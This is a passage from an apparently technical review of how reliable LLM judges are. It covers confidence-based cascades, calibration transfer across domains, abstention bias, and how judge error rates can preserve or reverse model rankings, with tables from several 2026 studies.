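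The cascade raised JudgeLM's average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half the cost of sending everything to GPT-4. The gain was largest on a set of safety comparisons, an unfamiliar task for JudgeLM, where accuracy rose from 82.8% to 96.4%.

On the Auto-J test, JudgeLM was right on 56% of the half it was most confident about, compared with 43% of a random half. Its confidence was therefore of some use outside its training data, but 44% of its most confident verdicts were still wrong. A cascade leaves those errors uncorrected, although GPT-4 itself scored only 57% on the whole test.

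Newer cascades aim for a guaranteed level of agreement with people. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), the user chooses a target such as 85%, and the method uses 500 labelled items to set how confident each judge must be before its verdict counts. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the idea to choices among several responses. The judge first draws up a shortlist that probably contains the response people prefer, then picks one or abstains. The first study tested its guarantees on random splits of the same datasets, so the labelled items resembled the test items. The guarantees do not cover a threshold that was set on older questions and then applied to newly written ones.

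### Does confidence stay informative?

A judge's confidence is calibrated if, among the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct, about 80% are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether an adjustment that improves calibration in one domain also works in another. Their eight domains included school mathematics, programming and summarisation. Each judge gave every answer a probability of being correct, and Afrin and Shihab adjusted these probabilities in two ways. Temperature scaling moves them all towards or away from 50%, and Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down.

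The table covers 448 transfers between domains across eight small judges. The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities, so a larger reduction is better.

| Adjustment | Source of labels | Average reduction in Brier score | Transfers where it did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Another domain | 0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 items from the new domain | 0.171 | 9% |
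| Platt scaling | Another domain | 0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 items from the new domain | 0.136 | 12% |

With both methods, 16 labels from the new domain worked better than labels from another domain, but the difference was much larger for Platt scaling. One likely reason is that Platt scaling shifts scores up or down depending on how many answers were correct in the domain where it was fitted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, showed the same pattern with Platt scaling. Labels from other domains worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, and 16 new labels improved it by the same amount.

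Neither adjustment normally changes the order of the answers, so neither can help a judge whose confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. For the eight small judges, a randomly chosen correct answer would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each domain had only 40 items, so results for individual transfers are rough.

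Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled data cannot show whether a judge's confidence is still reliable. For example, a judge might give half of the answers a 75% probability of being correct and the other half 25%. In one new domain, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are correct. In another, the figures are reversed. The judge's scores and the overall accuracy of the answers (50%) are the same in both domains, but in the second, the answers with higher scores are correct less often.

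Letting a judge abstain when its confidence is low works if confidence still separates good verdicts from bad. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) uses a panel of judge votes to predict which of two versions wins an A/B test, where different users see different versions. Cohen's kappa with the real results was 0.14 when the panel had to decide every case, and 0.29 when it decided only the 49% of cases with a clear margin of votes. Requiring unanimity reduced coverage to 25% without improving kappa further. The clear-margin threshold was one of four tried on the same data, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

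A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong when a case is unusual. In a pilot study for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose among legal rulings and could abstain if none fitted. When none of the rulings was correct, it still chose one in 60% of cases, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Requiring at least 90% confidence reduced these errors considerably, but finding such a threshold takes labelled data. The model was answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge faces a similar problem when neither response is right.

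When a judge abstains on some cases, its average covers only the cases it decides. Suppose a judge decides only the easier half of the answers, and 80% of that half are correct, compared with 30% of the other half. The pass rate on the decided cases would be 80%, but the true rate is 55%. To estimate the true rate, people need to label at least a random sample of the cases on which the judge abstains.

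### When a biased judge still ranks systems correctly

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, and J is above zero, then

observed difference = J × true difference.

A judge can rank two models correctly even if both scores are wrong, provided its error rates are the same for both. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6 would report 60% and 64% for models whose true rates are 50% and 60%. But if the weaker model's mistakes were more convincing, and the judge's specificity on them were only 0.3, that model would score 75% and rank first.

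*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicted that changing the judge would affect absolute scores more than comparisons. For example, in *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, replacing DeepSeek with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge raised scores by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference kept its direction. Comparisons may hold up better here than usual, because the study compared versions of the same models, which may make similar mistakes.

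Rankings were much less stable in a study of nine models from several companies. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges reassess 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and compared the results with users' votes. Users had a clear preference in 23 of the 36 possible pairs of models.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa with users' votes | Pairs ranked in the same order as by users (of 36) | Clear preferences reliably reproduced (of 23) |
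|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 | 7 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku ranked the models almost as users did, despite often disagreeing with individual votes. Their random errors largely averaged out, as in grading Olympiad proofs, and they usually needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce users' preferences. Luna scored Anthropic's models about 25 points higher than users did. Such a systematic preference does not average out, and even 100 verdicts per pair were not enough for Luna to reproduce most of the users' preferences. However, Luna ran with reasoning turned off. Users' votes also measure what people like, which may differ from what is correct.

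A second judge is only a partial check. Han and Kim accepted a result only if Luna and another judge agreed, which happened in eight of 23 comparisons. Seven of those eight results were right, but the other 15 comparisons had no result. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 comparisons, including the one they both got wrong.

Judge scores are particularly risky for new kinds of systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that LLM judges scored every LLM-based search system above rankings built from the human labels themselves, reversing the true order. A high correlation between judge and human scores across many systems can hide such a reversal, because the correlation depends on which systems the test includes.

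In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that correction can make a wrong ranking look more convincing. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
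| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates divides the raw difference between them by J, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If the raw scores favour the wrong model, this correction can enlarge that model's lead but never reverse it. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias there, but the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead.

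More comparisons by the same judge would not solve this. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate a response's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented. If longer responses win more often, they may be better or the judge may favour length, and the verdicts fit both explanations equally well. Among 15 judges, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so a team has to test its own judge.

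A team comparing an old model with a new one should label a random sample of each model's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and stating whether the models shared any labels. If J is low or differs clearly between the models, he advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.
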